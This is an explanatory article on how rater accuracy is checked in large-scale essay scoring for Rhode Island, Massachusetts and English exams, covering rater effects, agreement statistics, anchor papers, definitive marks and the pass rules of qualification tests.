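# Checking raters throughout large-scale essay scoring, and applying the same checks to automated graders of AI outputs

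## How large-scale essay scoring is organised and how raters go wrong

State tests in the United States and public examinations in England both depend on large-scale essay scoring, which assigns scores to very many student essays. A given score should mean the same thing whoever gave it. Testing programmes hire raters (also called scorers, readers, markers or examiners) to score the essays using a rubric, a written description of what earns each score point. Each rater sees only a small fraction of the essays, and often only one rater reads a given essay. A student's score can therefore depend on which rater read it.

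Ofqual (2025), England's exams regulator, counted more than 17 million exam scripts from about 1.3 million students in summer 2025, across all subjects. Exam boards filled around 73,000 examiner contracts to mark them, though the number of examiners is probably lower because one person can hold several contracts. American state programmes work with smaller staffs. The Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report* (2026) lists 388 raters and 24 supervisors for the state's English and mathematics tests in grades 3 to 8. About half of the raters had teaching experience or a teaching certificate, and 62 had scored tests for less than a year. They scored a single pool of answers from Rhode Island and Massachusetts, which use the same tests. One reading question had 7,367 double-scored responses. The programme sent 10% of responses to such questions to a second rater, so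 this one must have drawn something like 74,000 answers.

### From submission to reported score

When students type their essays on a state test, the files go straight to the scoring company; handwritten booklets are scanned. In England, students usually write on paper, and schools post the scripts to the exam boards' warehouses. Staff there remove the spines and feed the pages through machines that can scan 4 million sheets an hour, according to Schools Week's *Inside the exams factory*. Essays are sent without the student's name. Rhode Island's contractor, Measurement Incorporated, converts identifying details into codes, and examiners in England know neither the student nor the school, according to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026).

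Software then queues the essay and sends it to a rater who has qualified to score that question. In Rhode Island the rater works from home, on camera and at fixed hours. She reads the essay, compares it with the rubric and with anchor papers (pre-scored examples of each score point), and enters a score for each trait. For grades 6 to 8 the traits are idea development, scored from 0 to 5, and language conventions, scored from 0 to 3. An essay that is off topic or merely copies the prompt gets a code instead of a score. If the writing suggests that the student is in danger, the essay goes to senior staff.

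Each rater answers to a team leader, who watches the team's results and coaches its members. Team leaders answer to a scoring director, who is responsible for the overall quality of the scoring. Rhode Island assigned one director and two team leaders to each grade's writing questions. In a larger American programme, 1.7 million students in 11 states and territories took the test online in spring 2017. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) analysed data from that programme covering 1,329 raters in 98 teams, or about 14 raters per team.

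The programme can check the rater's work at several points on this path. Before she sees any live essays, she must reach a required accuracy on a qualification set, a short set of pre-scored papers. Once she has started, the software mixes validity papers into her queue. These look like live papers but already have a reference score agreed by senior staff. A second rater may score the same essay without knowing the first score, and some programmes send large disagreements to a third reader for adjudication. The team leader can also re-score essays that the rater has finished, which is known as a read-behind. If the rater's accuracy falls too far, the scoring leadership can void her scores for that period and have other people score the essays again. The score enters the student's result only after these checks.

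English exam boards often split the work by question instead, so that many examiners mark each student's paper. This limits the harm one examiner can do to any student, but a harsh examiner then slightly lowers the marks of many students. In Rhode Island in 2025, a scoring engine, which is software trained on human scores, gave the final score to the 90% of essays on which its confidence was highest, and expert raters scored the other 10%. Human raters scored all the reading and mathematics answers.

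In England, schools can also ask the exam board to review a mark after students receive their results. Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* reports that schools requested reviews of 2.7% of the 14.9 million component entries in summer 2025 for GCSEs, the exams that students take at about 16. A commentator in Tes, an education magazine, calculated from Ofqual's data that 37.3% of the reviewed marks changed, which is about 1% of all the marks given. As an estimate of the marking's error rate, 37.3% is probably too high, because schools tend to query marks they find suspicious, and 1% is probably too low, because nobody reviewed the other 97% of marks.

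A review can also change marks only on narrow grounds. The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* argued that many thousands more students could have passed if senior examiners had graded them. According to Dân trí's *Gần 40.000 học sinh Anh đối mặt nguy cơ thi lại*, a Vietnamese report on that analysis, a review can change a mark only where the first examiner's approach was unreasonable, not where examiners merely disagree. If so, a harsh but defensible mark stands, and the exam board can realistically prevent it only during marking.

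### Rater effects

Rater effects are errors of judgement that make a score higher or lower than the work deserves. Take five essays with reference scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a six-point scale, and three imaginary raters who each go wrong in a different way:

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Essay 5 | Mean error | Mean size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | | |
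| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Central tendency | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Random inaccuracy | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0.8 |

Severity is a tendency to score below the standard, and leniency is the opposite. The severe rater in this example takes a point from every essay but keeps the essays in the right order. Central tendency is overuse of the middle scores. The rater who shows it scores weak essays too high and strong essays too low, and her average is exactly right. Random inaccuracy has no direction. In this example, it produces the same mean error and the same mean size of error as central tendency, so a team leader who looked only at those two figures could not tell the raters apart. She would have to plot the errors against the reference scores, where central tendency appears as a slope and random inaccuracy as scatter. The random rater also puts essays in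 the wrong order, ranking the essay worth 3 below the essay worth 2.

A programme can add back the point that a severe rater consistently takes off, but it cannot recover the right scores from random ones without having the essays read again. Ofqual explains that English exam boards may adjust an examiner's marks if the examiner misses the standard in a consistent way. If the marking is inconsistent, the board stops the examiner from marking and reviews the work already marked.

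Halo occurs when a rater gives one essay several scores and lets one impression influence them all. Suppose an essay deserves 5 out of 5 for idea development and 1 out of 3 for language conventions, but a rater who admires the argument gives it 5 and 3. The first score is correct, and the second could look like ordinary leniency. Halo shows up over a batch of essays, when the rater's scores on the two traits correlate more strongly than the reference scores do.

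Drift is a change over time in how a rater, or a whole group of raters, applies the standard. For example, a rater might give a 4 to essays that deserve a 4 in the first week, but give a 3 to essays of the same quality by the third. If she scored the same number of essays in each of those weeks, her average error across the two is −0.5, even though it was 0 in the first week and −1 in the third. A programme that waits for the season's totals will miss the drift or notice it only after releasing the scores.

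Glazer and Wolfe (2020), in *Understanding and Interpreting Human Scoring*, group the influences on such errors into rater characteristics, response content and the context of the rating. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* examined all three in the American programme of 2017 by comparing 644,670 scores on validity papers with the reference scores. The average gap was 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 2, roughly equivalent to raters missing by one point on 15 papers in every 100. The responses themselves accounted for 22% of the variation in the size of the gap, since some are harder to score than others. Differences between raters accounted for roughly 3% and differences between teams for less than 1%, while 71% remained unexplained. Neither experience nor education predicted accuracy. Raters as a group did not drift, though individuals varied a good deal from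 day to day.

These results probably understate the problems with scoring essays, because the responses were short, the scale had three points, and the raters had already passed a qualification test and knew that supervisors monitored their work. The study also comes from Measurement Incorporated, which sells scoring. More importantly, it measured the size of each gap but not its direction, so a severe rater and an equally lenient one would look identical, and the 3% is not evidence that raters are equally severe.

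### Measuring agreement between raters

Live papers have no reference score, so on those a programme can only compare one rater with another. It usually does so with four statistics. The following table covers 100 papers that two invented raters, A and B, have both scored on a six-point scale:

| Number of papers | Rater A's score | Rater B's score | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
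| 30 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 30 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Exact agreement is the share of papers that get the same score from both raters, here 60% (30 + 20 + 10 = 60). Adjacent agreement is the share with scores one point apart, here 40%. Some programmes also count exact matches as adjacent, which would make adjacent agreement 100%, so a reader has to find out which definition is being used. The Rhode Island Department of Education defines adjacent scores as those that differ "by no more than one point", which would include exact matches, but its tables leave them out.

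Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) corrects agreement for chance. It also squares each gap between the raters, so that a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement:

QWK = 1 − (observed mean squared gap ÷ mean squared gap expected by chance)

In the table, 40 papers have a gap of one point and the rest have none, so the observed value is 0.40. The chance value is the mean squared gap we would expect if B's 100 scores were assigned to the essays at random. It equals the variance of A's scores (the average squared distance from their mean), plus the variance of B's scores, plus the square of the difference between the two means. A's scores have a mean of 3.9 and a variance of 1.29; B's have a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 2.45. The chance value is therefore 1.29 + 2.45 + 0.4² = 3.90, and QWK = 1 − 0.40/3.90 = 0.90. QWK is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement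 no better than chance.

The standardised mean difference (SMD) is the difference between the two means divided by the pooled standard deviation, which is the square root of the average of the two variances:

SMD = (3.5 − 3.9) ÷ √((1.29 + 2.45)/2) = −0.4 ÷ 1.37 = −0.29

So B scores almost a third of a standard deviation lower than A, but ranks the essays exactly as A does, including ties. A rank correlation would therefore be 1, and a QWK of 0.90 would raise little concern. Of the four figures, only the SMD shows that one rater is harsher on average. If the pass mark is 3, A passes 90 students and B passes 60, so 30 students pass or fail depending on who read their essays.

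On Rhode Island's grade 3 reading question, raters agreed exactly on 61.2% of the double-scored responses and were one point apart on 35.6%, very close to the figures for A and B. The state has no such figures for its 2025 essays because no two people scored the same one. The SMD was only −0.04, so the disagreements ran in both directions and nearly cancelled out. QWK was 0.67, much lower than in the invented example, although the raters disagreed only slightly more. This is mostly because the scores are closer together on this question's four-point scale. Chance alone would produce a mean squared gap of about 1.5, compared with 3.90 in the invented example, so the same disagreement lowers QWK more. That makes it risky to compare QWK across questions. Still, the mathematics answers reached values from 0.85 to 0.98 on scales about as short, so it seems safe to conclude that raters find prose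 harder to agree on.

An SMD near zero over thousands of randomly paired readings can also hide severe raters, because they are the first reader about as often as the second and their severity cancels out in the average. (Rhode Island's grade 4 reading question had an SMD of 0.19, which is odd, since random pairing should have brought it close to zero.) To find a severe rater, a programme has to compare her scores with those that other raters gave the same papers.

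Even then, the programme would know only that the raters differ. B may be severe, A may be lenient, or both may have moved away from the rubric by different amounts. If the whole team drifts in the same way, exact agreement stays high and the SMD stays near zero, even though raters are now giving a 4 to essays of a different quality. So besides measuring agreement among raters, a programme needs a way to check, while scoring is still under way, that scores still mean what the rubric says.

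## Choosing anchor papers and fixing their scores

Papers with known scores make that check possible only if the scores are right. Massachusetts and Rhode Island set these scores at benchmarking meetings, where specialists and state officials score student responses before raters train on them.

### The benchmarking meeting

Massachusetts benchmarks new questions while still trying them out on students. MCAS, the state's testing programme, set out the steps in its February 2017 scoring specifications. The contractor's staff read unscored responses and picked some that covered the whole score range. They put these in a pack, ordered from strongest to weakest, with the question, the rubric and a suggested set of anchor papers. They left out scores and comments unless the state asked for them.

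A committee of scoring specialists, test developers and state officials then discussed the responses, and the state officials decided the final scores. The contractor's staff built the training materials from those scores. Nobody could change an anchor paper without the state's consent.

Leaving the scores off was sensible. In *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, written for Ofqual, Morin, Black and colleagues found that examiners who could see an earlier mark usually kept it, and that their marks varied less than those of examiners who marked the same work blind. But even without scores, the committee can tell roughly what staff thought of each paper if the pack runs from strongest to weakest. A programme that wants independent judgements could shuffle the pack and have each member write down a score before the discussion starts.

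The committee can also change the rubric. The Rhode Island Department of Education lists this as one goal of the meetings for its 2025 tests, along with revising the scoring notes, which explain how the rubric applies to a particular question. Each meeting covered one grade and subject, and its decisions became final when Massachusetts officials approved them. If the committee changes the rubric partway through, it should recheck the papers it has already scored, since some may now deserve a different score.

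### Dividing the papers into sets

Staff then divide the papers into sets for different purposes. Anchor papers are clear and typical, because raters will keep comparing live essays with them. Rhode Island's anchor sets have two or three papers at each score point. Each paper needs a rationale for its score, or a rater might conclude that an essay earned its 4 by being long. In California, teachers score some practice tests themselves. CAASPP-ELPAC's *On-Demand Learning Module* has them read anchor papers with comments explaining each score, then score a separate set and compare their scores with an answer key.

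Practice sets contain the essays that are hard to score. Rhode Island's include very short or disorganised essays, unusually creative ones, and essays with features of two or more score points. The trainer can use these to explain where one score ends and the next begins.

Rhode Island's qualification sets return to clear, typical papers, with ten in each set. If a rater gets these wrong, she has probably misunderstood the rubric, whereas on a disputed paper she might disagree with the committee. But passing is weak evidence of how well she will score difficult essays.

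Under the 2017 Massachusetts specifications, the committee reviewed 75 to 100 responses and 12 or 13 proposed anchor papers for a question that asked students to write about a text. For other open-response questions, it reviewed 30 to 45 responses and, again, 12 or 13 proposed anchors. Staff chose 4 to 12 practice papers and a qualification set of 10 from the reviewed responses, with at least one practice paper at each score point where possible. They could add more practice and qualification papers, with the state's approval, if raters in the trial found kinds of answer the committee had not seen.

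The pool of validity papers should resemble the live work, with some papers that are easy to score and some that are hard. *Marking consistency metrics*, a 2018 report for Ofqual by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, warns that a pool of easy papers makes marking look more consistent than it is, and a pool of unusually hard ones makes it look less consistent. It recommends covering the full range of marks, including zero and full marks. In Rhode Island, the scoring leadership picks the validity papers, while anchor sets need state approval. If the aim is an independent check, the validity papers seem to need outside approval more than the anchor sets do, because the people responsible for the scoring also choose the papers that test it.

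### Definitive marks and tolerances

In England, the principal examiner, who is the most senior examiner for an exam paper, sets the standard. Before live marking begins, senior examiners choose responses to use as seeds (the English name for validity papers) and give each a definitive mark. One examiner may do this alone or several may confer, and exam boards keep no formal record of who took part. The definitive mark also counts towards the student's result, so a mistake harms that student and causes examiners to be misjudged.

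Examiners' marks can differ from the definitive mark within a set tolerance. *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* describes this tolerance as a range around the marks of the principal examiner or a team leader. On an American scale of four to six points, the only realistic choices are an exact match or one point either way. But if an essay is worth 40 marks, the board has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

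One starting point is how far examiners usually differ. In the first edition of *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira found that the spread of examiners' marks around the definitive mark grows roughly in proportion to the marks available. Benton (2019), in *Which is better: one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers?*, estimated from their charts that the standard deviation is about 12% of a question's maximum. That is about 0.7 marks on a 6-mark question and 4.8 on a 40-mark essay. For a whole exam paper, whose questions are worth m₁, m₂ and so on:

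Standard deviation ≈ 0.12 × √(m₁² + m₂² + …)

A paper with three questions worth 10, 20 and 30 marks has a spread of 0.12 × √1,400, or about 4.5 marks. A paper with sixty one-mark questions is also out of 60, but its spread is 0.12 × √60, or about 0.9 marks. The formula assumes that an examiner's errors on different questions are unrelated. If one severe examiner marks the whole script, the errors add up and the spread will be wider.

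Rhead and colleagues simulated how far marks would differ from the definitive mark on two real exam papers, each worth 60 marks. On one, 94.6% of scripts fell within 1 mark of the definitive mark. On the other, 58.7% fell within 1 mark and 94.4% within 3. So a board that wanted its tolerance to cover about 95% of normal marking would set it at 1 mark for the first paper and 3 for the second.

However, those figures describe how examiners mark rather than how they should, so a board that relied on them alone would allow the largest differences where marking was worst. The board also has to consider how many marks each grade spans. If each spans six, a 3-mark difference could move any script in a middle grade up or down a grade. An examiner who is always 2 marks too severe would never fall outside a tolerance of 3, so the board needs to check the direction of the differences as well as their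 size.

### When experts disagree

A reference score is a judgement, and experienced examiners do not always agree with it. Morin and colleagues recruited seven groups of experienced examiners, four in English language and three in biology. Each group worked on 100 scripts from summer 2016 that schools had sent for review. Every examiner marked 50 clean scripts and reviewed another 50 that showed the original marks. The researchers then picked 120 responses on which the marks differed and held a day-long meeting with each group to ask why.

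They sorted the reasons into four categories, and a response could fall into more than one:

| Reason for the disagreement | Example | Biology (64 responses) | English (56 responses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural error: an examiner did not follow the mark scheme | Taking the mark from the scheme for another question | 21 | 15 |
| Attentional error: an examiner missed or misread something | Crediting "vasoconstricts" when the student wrote that the blood does it, not the blood vessels | 23 | 2 |
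| Inferential uncertainty: the student's meaning is unclear | A missing "than" reverses the meaning of a sentence | 51 | 35 |
| Definitional uncertainty: the mark scheme does not settle what the answer is worth | A student spells hard words correctly and easy ones wrongly | 15 | 46 or 48 (the authors give both) |

Examiners can avoid procedural and attentional errors by following the mark scheme and reading carefully. But inferential and definitional uncertainty can lead two careful examiners to different marks that are both legitimate. Some English mark schemes even contained conflicting instructions. A top answer had to be "consistently focused on the question", but examiners had to ignore irrelevant material.

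The researchers deliberately chose difficult responses, so the counts do not measure how often examiners disagree in general. The examiners also explained their marks after the fact, and some could not remember what they had given. Still, definitional uncertainty affected more than 80% of the English responses and less than a quarter of the biology ones. For essays, much of the disagreement seems to come from the mark scheme, so telling examiners to be more careful would not remove it.

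Since 2016, England's rules have barred reviewers from changing a mark over a difference of opinion. Ofqual, the regulator, concluded in *Distinguishing between marking errors and differences of opinion* (2017) that reviewers could tell such differences from errors, and reported that more than half of the reviews in 2016 left the mark unchanged. But an unchanged mark is weak evidence that the reviewer made the distinction well, because examiners in the hard-to-mark study readily stuck with a mark they could see.

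The meetings also showed how a group can appear to agree when it doesn't. Senior examiners in biology argued freely with the principal examiner, but those in English deferred, and were often reluctant to admit that they had given a different mark unless it was very close to the principal examiner's. If a benchmarking committee behaves like the English groups, its agreed scores may be one person's scores. This is another reason to collect written scores before the discussion.

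If experts still disagree about a paper's score after rereading it, the programme's next step depends on why they disagree. If the rubric has a gap, the committee can write a rule into the scoring notes, rescore the paper and use it for practice. If nobody can tell what the student meant, a rule won't help, so the committee should record that either score is acceptable. Such a paper should stay out of the anchor and qualification sets, where raters need one clear answer. It can stay in the validity pool if the software accepts both scores, but English exam boards' systems store only one definitive mark, according to Rhead and colleagues. Removing every disputed paper would leave a pool that is easier to score than the live work.

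### How often students receive the definitive grade

Rhead and colleagues (2018) estimated how likely a student is to get the grade that the definitive marks would have produced. They used 16.4 million marking records from 2017, nearly all from seeds. For each question, they calculated the mean and variance of the differences from the definitive mark, then added these up across the whole exam. They assumed the differences followed a normal distribution, calculated the chance that a script with a given mark would stay within the same grade boundaries, and averaged over the marks students actually received.

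For example, suppose the differences average zero and have a standard deviation of 4 marks. A script in the middle of a grade 16 marks wide has about a 95% chance of getting the definitive grade. If the grade is only 8 marks wide, the chance falls to 68%, even though the examiners are just as consistent. A script right on a boundary has roughly a 50% chance in either case. The estimates therefore depend on the design of the exam as well as the marking.

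Averages for single exam papers varied widely by subject. The following figures come from adding 0.05 to the thresholds that Rhead and colleagues set at 0.05 below each subject's mean:

| Subject | Exam papers | Mean chance of the definitive grade |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 0.88 |
| Chemistry | 37 | 0.86 |
| Biology | 39 | 0.79 |
| French | 14 | 0.74 |
| Psychology | 15 | 0.64 |
| Geography | 31 | 0.60 |
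| Economics | 19 | 0.58 |
| English language | 19 | 0.52 |
| English literature | 27 | 0.51 |
| History | 64 | 0.51 |
| English language and literature | 11 | 0.45 |

Students usually take several papers for one qualification, and differences between examiners partly cancel out across them. Combining three equal papers triples the marks available but multiplies the standard deviation of these differences by only √3, or about 1.7. Students are therefore more likely to get the definitive grade for a whole qualification than for a single paper, with probabilities ranging from 0.96 in mathematics to 0.52 in English language and literature. In every qualification, students had more than a 95% chance of getting the definitive grade or one next to it.

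These figures are not error rates, since a mark can differ from the definitive mark and still be legitimate. One critic of exam marking claimed in a British Sunday newspaper that a quarter of grades are "objectively wrong", and the blog post *Why do assessment commentators denigrate examiners and exam marking?* objected that this misunderstands assessment. The objection has merit, but a student can still miss a grade because of a legitimate difference, when another examiner might have awarded it.

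In *Marking consistency studies*, Holmes, Morin and colleagues checked the live data by having up to eight examiners each mark the same 100 scripts for 23 exam papers. Differences between examiners were slightly larger than in the live data, but the papers that examiners marked least consistently were largely the same in both. The researchers compared each examiner's marks with the group's median as well as with the principal examiner's marks, which helps if the principal examiner is the one who differs from the rest.

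### When the reference score is wrong

Benton tested whether the definitive mark is the best mark available. He took 10,786 seed scripts from 724 exam papers set by OCR, an English exam board, and compared each definitive mark with the average mark from at least five junior examiners. He then checked which better predicted the student's results in other exams. In science and mathematics there was little difference, with mean correlations with those results of 0.788 for the definitive mark and 0.793 for the juniors' average. In subjects other than science, mathematics and languages, the juniors' average did better, at 0.771 compared with 0.744. This was true even though the averages included marks from examiners whom the board later stopped from marking.

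Averaging cancels out individual examiners' quirks, which remain in a single definitive mark, so the result does not mean that a typical junior examiner is better than the principal examiner. Junior examiners may also have responded to signs of general ability that have nothing to do with the question. Benton dismisses that explanation as fanciful, but some English examiners in the hard-to-mark study did judge students by their handwriting or by how able they seemed. Even so, treating the definitive mark as correct is hard to defend when many trained examiners agree on another one.

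A wrong reference score can make an accurate rater look worse than an inaccurate one. Suppose a programme tests two invented raters, C and D, on ten validity papers. The committee scored two of the papers as 4s, but a careful second reading would show that they deserve a 3:

| Papers | Deserved score | Reference score | Rater C | Rater D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4–5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
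| 6–8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 9–10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose two of ten anchor papers have reference scores that are too high. Rater C scores all ten papers correctly, so she matches only eight of the reference scores, and the programme records her as 80% accurate and slightly severe. Rater D scores the same two papers too generously and is recorded as 100% accurate. If the programme retrains everyone below 90%, it will teach C to score those two papers too generously as well.

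To spot a wrong reference score, the programme has to look at all the scores that raters gave each paper, not at one rater at a time. If most raters gave papers 4 and 5 a score of 3, the reference score may be wrong, as Rhead and colleagues note about seeds whose most common mark differs from the definitive one. But the training may have misled everyone instead, so senior staff should reread each paper, ideally without seeing either score. If they change the reference score, they should recalculate the accuracy of every rater who scored the paper and reconsider any action they took based on the old figures.

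## Training and qualifying raters

Raters learn the agreed scores one question at a time. In Rhode Island, even experienced raters must train on each new question and pass a test on it before they score live work. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021), from the testing company ETS, accepts a test on a different question if the rubric is general and raters need no special knowledge of the subject.

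### Learning from anchor and practice papers

Rhode Island's training in 2025 began with an introduction to the state's tests. The trainer then went through the question, rubric and scoring notes, and the raters worked through the anchor papers, practice papers and qualification set. The scoring directors had trained beforehand and completed two qualification sets of their own.

Under the 2017 Massachusetts MCAS specifications, the trainer announced the score of each anchor paper and explained it using the rubric. Raters scored each practice paper on their own before the trainer gave the reference score and discussed the reasons for it. According to ETS, written commentaries replace the discussion when training is online.

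Explanations of the practice scores matter because a rater can give the right score for the wrong reason. In *Online standardisation*, a study for Ofqual, Morin, Holmes and Black watched eight examiners from four English exam boards train online in 2016. Some read the written explanation only when their mark differed from the definitive mark. The researchers also surveyed 12,681 examiners. Of these, 70% could see an explanation for all or most practice answers, and 17% could see none.

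Experienced raters may need less explanation than this suggests. Davis (2014) studied experienced teachers scoring a speaking test. In their first session, the teachers had example responses but no training or rubric, yet their severity and consistency already met the usual standard for such tests. Training then brought their scores closer to each other's and to the reference scores, while further practice made little difference. New raters probably gain more from training. Morin and colleagues cite research in which it helped inexperienced examiners more than experienced ones, and helped most on questions that were complicated to mark.

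### The pass rules

Both states used qualification sets of ten papers but set slightly different standards:

| Who took the test | Exact matches needed | Scores allowed to be more than one point off |
|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island raters, 2025 | 7 | 0 |
| Massachusetts raters, 2017 | 7 | 1 |
| Massachusetts supervisors, 2017 | 8 | 1 |

Massachusetts required raters to reach 70% exact agreement and 90% exact or adjacent agreement. Supervisors and team leaders whose own scores could become a student's final score had to reach 80% exact agreement.

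Raters in both states had two attempts to qualify, each on a different set of papers. In Massachusetts, a rater who failed the first set discussed its papers with the trainer and reviewed the anchor papers before trying the second. A rater who failed both sets could not score that question. For essays with two traits, the Rhode Island Department of Education required raters to meet the standard on each trait separately. Otherwise a rater who scored language conventions very accurately could pass while misjudging the development of ideas.

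Exam boards in England set their own rules for qualifying examiners, and the rules vary by subject. One mathematics examiner told Morin and colleagues that her board used to allow two wrong answers out of ten on the qualification items for a question, but now allowed only one. An examiner whose marks are acceptable 90% of the time would pass the old test 93% of the time and the new one 74%.

### Luck in a ten-paper test

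Those percentages come from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of successes in a fixed number of tries. Suppose a rater would match the reference score on 60% of papers if she scored a very large number of them. This is her true accuracy, which the programme cannot see. If she has the same chance of a match on every paper, her chance of exactly *k* matches in ten is:

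P(*k*) = [10! ÷ (*k*! × (10 − *k*)!)] × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(10 − *k*)

This gives 21.5% for seven matches, 12.1% for eight, 4.0% for nine and 0.6% for ten. She therefore has a 38% chance of reaching the bar of seven, although her true accuracy is well below 70%. The following table gives the chance of passing for other raters and for longer sets with the same 70% bar:

| True accuracy | Ten papers, one attempt | Ten papers, two attempts | Twenty papers, one attempt | Fifty papers, one attempt |
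|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 31% | 6% | Less than 1% |
| 60% | 38% | 62% | 25% | 10% |
| 70% | 65% | 88% | 61% | 57% |
| 80% | 88% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

A second attempt helps weak raters far more than strong ones, because strong raters have usually passed already. It gives raters who failed another chance to pass by luck, but doesn't retest those who passed by luck the first time. A single set of twenty papers takes no more reading than two sets of ten, and it would pass the 60% rater only 25% of the time instead of 62%. However, the two-attempt figures assume that she learns nothing between attempts. If the retraining works, some raters who pass the second time will have improved enough to deserve it.

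A fifty-paper set separates weaker raters from stronger ones much better than a ten-paper set, but it takes more work. Consider a hypothetical group of 100 trainees, 20 with a true accuracy of 60% and 80 with a true accuracy of 80%. Allowing up to two attempts at ten papers would admit about 12 of the weaker raters and 79 of the stronger ones, while one attempt at fifty papers would admit about 2 and 78. However, the trainees would have to score 5,000 papers in total instead of about 1,220, and senior staff would have to agree on reference scores for many more papers. Starting with ten papers and giving more only to raters who finish near the passing score, including those just above it, would take less work.

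Luck also affects which raters pass when large errors are banned. On Rhode Island's grade 3 reading question, two raters were more than a point apart on about 3% of responses. Suppose a rater is more than a point from the reference score on 3% of papers and matches it exactly on 80%. Her chance of passing one set is 86% under the Massachusetts rule, which allows one large error, but 68% under Rhode Island's, which allows none. For a rater with the same rate of large errors but 60% exact accuracy, the chance falls only from 38% to 32%. In this example, the stricter rule reduces the better rater's chance of passing more than the weaker rater's. The rule makes more sense if weak raters make many more large errors than strong ones, which seems likely, but a set of ten papers is almost too small to detect the difference.

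Scoring two traits also makes the test harder to pass. If a rater is 80% accurate on each trait and her errors on the two are unrelated, she has a 77% chance of getting at least seven exact matches on both in a single set.

Ten papers also can't show much about central tendency. Rhode Island's sets include every score point, so in a set for a trait scored from 0 to 5, most scores have only one or two papers. If there is one paper at each end of the scale, a rater who never gives a 0 or a 5 can still match the other eight and pass.

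### Recalibration before a day's scoring

For questions without validity papers, Massachusetts also used recalibration sets, which are short tests of whether raters still apply the standard they learned. From the second day of scoring a question, each rater scored five pre-scored papers every morning and needed four exact matches to begin live work (the usual 70% standard would be 3.5).

With so few papers, chance decides many of the results. A rater with a true accuracy of 80% would fail about one morning in four, while a rater with a true accuracy of 60% would pass about one morning in three. It was therefore sensible not to dismiss a rater for failing. She discussed the papers with senior staff, who decided when she could start and then re-scored more of her work. The main benefit is probably that everyone looks at the same papers and the same reasons before starting.

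Staff could build recalibration sets from recently scored papers if two people had given the same score and a specialist or supervisor approved. But if the whole team had become harsher during the week, two raters could easily agree on a score that was too low, and everyone else would then learn the harsher standard from the recalibration set. The specifications also allowed papers from the original benchmarking meeting, which avoid this problem.

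Experienced raters may not need recalibration every day. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019) had 46 experienced raters score up to 630 essays each, with each rater assigned one of two question types. The effect of calibration on the first day lasted for at least three days of scoring. They concluded that calibrating less often was unlikely to make GRE scores less accurate, although accuracy may also depend on the question type. The study is weak evidence about new raters on a state test, because it included only experienced raters and its mix of scores did not necessarily match live work. ETS, which runs the GRE, also saves money if it calibrates less often.

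### Whether passing predicts later accuracy

A programme cannot easily tell from its own records whether its qualification test predicts later accuracy, because raters who fail never score live essays. Suppose trainees match the reference scores on three to ten of the qualification papers, and those with more matches tend to score more accurately later. If passing requires seven matches, the programme has later results only for trainees with seven or more. The relationship looks weaker within that narrow range, so a useful test can appear useless. Statisticians call this restriction of range. McCaffrey and colleagues recommend correcting for it statistically or running a study in which raters who failed also score essays.

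Ricker-Pedley (2011), in *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, avoided the problem by having 45 raters score a calibration set of 75 GRE essays and then another 100 essays, all on a retired question and all with scores that experts had checked. Raters who were more accurate on the first set also tended to be more accurate on the second. Longer calibration tests were more reliable and predicted later exact agreement better, but even a ten-paper test had what she considered a reasonable correlation with later accuracy.

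The ten-paper test also gave raters the same pass or fail result as the full 75 papers 87% of the time. That seems better than the binomial table would suggest, but the figure is easy to overrate. It compares the short test with a longer one, not with later scoring. If most of the 45 raters passed the long test, a short test that passed everyone would also have agreed with it most of the time. If the ten papers were among the 75, that overlap would also explain some of the agreement.

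Ricker-Pedley also tried barring raters from giving any discrepant scores, which usually means scores more than a point off. This improved the correlation with later exact agreement, but short tests then classified raters much less accurately, probably because one unlucky paper can fail a good rater, as in the Rhode Island example. A programme that wants to ban large errors therefore has a good reason to use more than ten papers. Her study supports using calibration to screen raters, but she called for more research on pass marks and on scoring under ordinary working conditions.

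In England, examiners could sometimes qualify without meeting the standard on scripts they had not seen before. A geography examiner told Morin and colleagues that examiners who missed the standard sometimes got the same scripts back and corrected their marks using the team leader's feedback before moving on to live marking. This may be good teaching, but it is hardly a test, since the examiners already know what they got wrong. An English examiner who also led a team said he would ask for a second set of five scripts only if real problems remained after a talk with the examiner. Only eight people took part in the interviews, so they cannot show how common either practice was.

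The survey also doesn't measure whether online training made examiners accurate. About two thirds of the examiners felt confident in their marking by the time live marking began, and 96% did by the middle of it. Those who weren't confident at the start may have needed more practice, or they may have been accurate but cautious. Earlier research cited in the report found that examiners' confidence can be unrelated to their accuracy, or even negatively related to it.

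### Remote and in-person training

Remote training lets a programme hire people across the country without paying for travel or a building. Rhode Island trained its raters live over Microsoft Teams in 2025. In 2017, Massachusetts allowed trainers to work in person, over a video link or through recorded lessons.

The available experiments have found no loss of accuracy when raters train online instead of face to face. Chamberlain and Taylor (2011, summarised by Morin and colleagues) compared online and face-to-face training in two groups of experienced examiners who were marking an exam paper for the first time. Each examiner marked 30 scripts before training and 30 afterwards. Both groups moved closer to the definitive marks, and the type of training made no significant difference. Even before training, both groups ranked the scripts well, perhaps because they had learned much of the standard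 from the mark scheme alone.

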